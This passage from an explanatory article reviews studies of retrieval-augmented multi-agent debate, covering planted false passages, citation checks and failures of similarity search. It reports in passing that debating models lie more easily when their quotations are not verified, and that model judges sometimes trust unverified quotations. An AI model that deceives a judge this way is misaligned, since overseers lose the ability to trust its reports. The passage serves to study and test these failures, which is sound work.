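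A later test was much less favourable to MADAM-RAG. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) rebuilt the system with GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 factual questions, each with ten passages. With no false passages added, MADAM-RAG answered 56.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.0% for ordinary retrieval with one model call. MADAM-RAG hedged or gave no answer on 41.4% of the questions.

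A likely reason is that a search for ten passages may find only one or two that contain the answer. The agents with the other passages then report that the answer isn't there, or give a different one, and the aggregator has to resolve a disagreement that doesn't exist among the sources. Korn's version also departed from the published description by using a different model and having agents read one another's full answers instead of a summary, and these differences may explain part of the shortfall.

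Korn also added one plausible false passage per question. The fairest comparison is limited to questions that a system had answered correctly before the passage was added and for which the search returned the passage. On these questions, the passage misled ordinary retrieval 49.3% of the time and MADAM-RAG 44.7%, a difference within the margin of error. It misled a single agent that could search repeatedly only 14.9% of the time. The ability to search for more evidence protected the system more than having ten agents discuss the evidence already found.

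### Four remaining failures and how to catch them

| Failure | Example for the Everest claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed retrieval | The search returns only lists of tall mountains | On items with known evidence, count how often the search finds it |
| Faithful use of a wrong source | A page says Everest's summit is farthest from Earth's centre, and the agents repeat it accurately | Look for an independent source; plant false passages in a test set |
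| A citation that doesn't support the statement | A genuine quotation about height above sea level backs a statement about distance from the centre | Match the quotation to the source, then judge separately whether it supports the statement |
| A similar but misleading passage | A page on "the highest summit on Earth" shares the claim's words but uses another measure | Relabel the item without the passage and see whether the label changes |

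Motger and colleagues note that debate that relies on retrieval depends on how accurate the search is and which evidence the agents select. In Korn's initial set of 3,452 questions, the search put a passage marked as containing the answer in its top ten for only about 1,070 (31%). Some of the others may have had a usable passage that nobody had marked. A faithfulness score can't detect missed passages because it compares an answer only with what the search found. Reporting accuracy separately for items where the search succeeded and where it failed shows whether to repair the search or the panel.

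Grounding can fail when models faithfully use a wrong source, and longer debate can make this worse. *When to Trust Context* (2025) gave debating models passages that were either accurate or altered to be misleading. Between one round and five, one model's accuracy rose from 70% to 96% with accurate passages but fell from 57% to 45% with misleading ones. The agents came to rely more on the passage whether or not it was accurate. A test set with only accurate passages would have shown a large improvement and missed the harm, so tests should also include passages with planted falsehoods.

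**Citations that don't support the statement.** A program can easily catch invented quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who hadn't read the story. A program compared each quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

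After reading debates with quotations, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Removing the quotations lowered the model judge's accuracy because debaters could lie more easily. The model judge did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, so deleting those quotations is safer than flagging them.

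An exact match proves that the words are in the source, but not that they support the statement, so someone has to read the sentences around the quotation and judge whether it does. It also doesn't prove that the debater chose the right words to quote. People misjudged 12% of the debates. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the correct answer had used poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In 26% of the misjudged debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

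An opponent with the full text can supply what the other side left out. When a single adviser argued for one answer, human judges were wrong 22% of the time. In 74% of those errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer.

Retrieved passages can mislead a model because most search programs rank them by similarity of meaning or wording, not usefulness. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (Ayromlou, Sehgal and Narayana, 2026) tested agents that tried to change an opponent's mind on 200 topics, using argument plans retrieved by similarity from debates on other subjects. The weaker model's success rate fell from 72.0% without the plans to 65.0% with them, though with 200 topics the fall could be due to chance. The stronger model's rate rose from 69.5% to 78.5%. When the system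 instead chose plans by the type of logical flaw in the opponent's argument, the rates were 81.5% for the weaker model and 84.0% for the stronger one.

Similarity search creates the same risk when agents label posts using a codebook, though labelling is a different task from persuading an opponent. For the post about towing cars into the sea, it may return policy examples about parking when the agents need examples about jokes. Filing each example under the clause it illustrates would let the program search by the rule in dispute. Relabelling the post without an example, or with a different one on the same subject, shows how much the example influenced the label. A changed label helps a reviewer decide which passages to read, but it doesn't prove that the example was misleading, since a good example should also change some labels.
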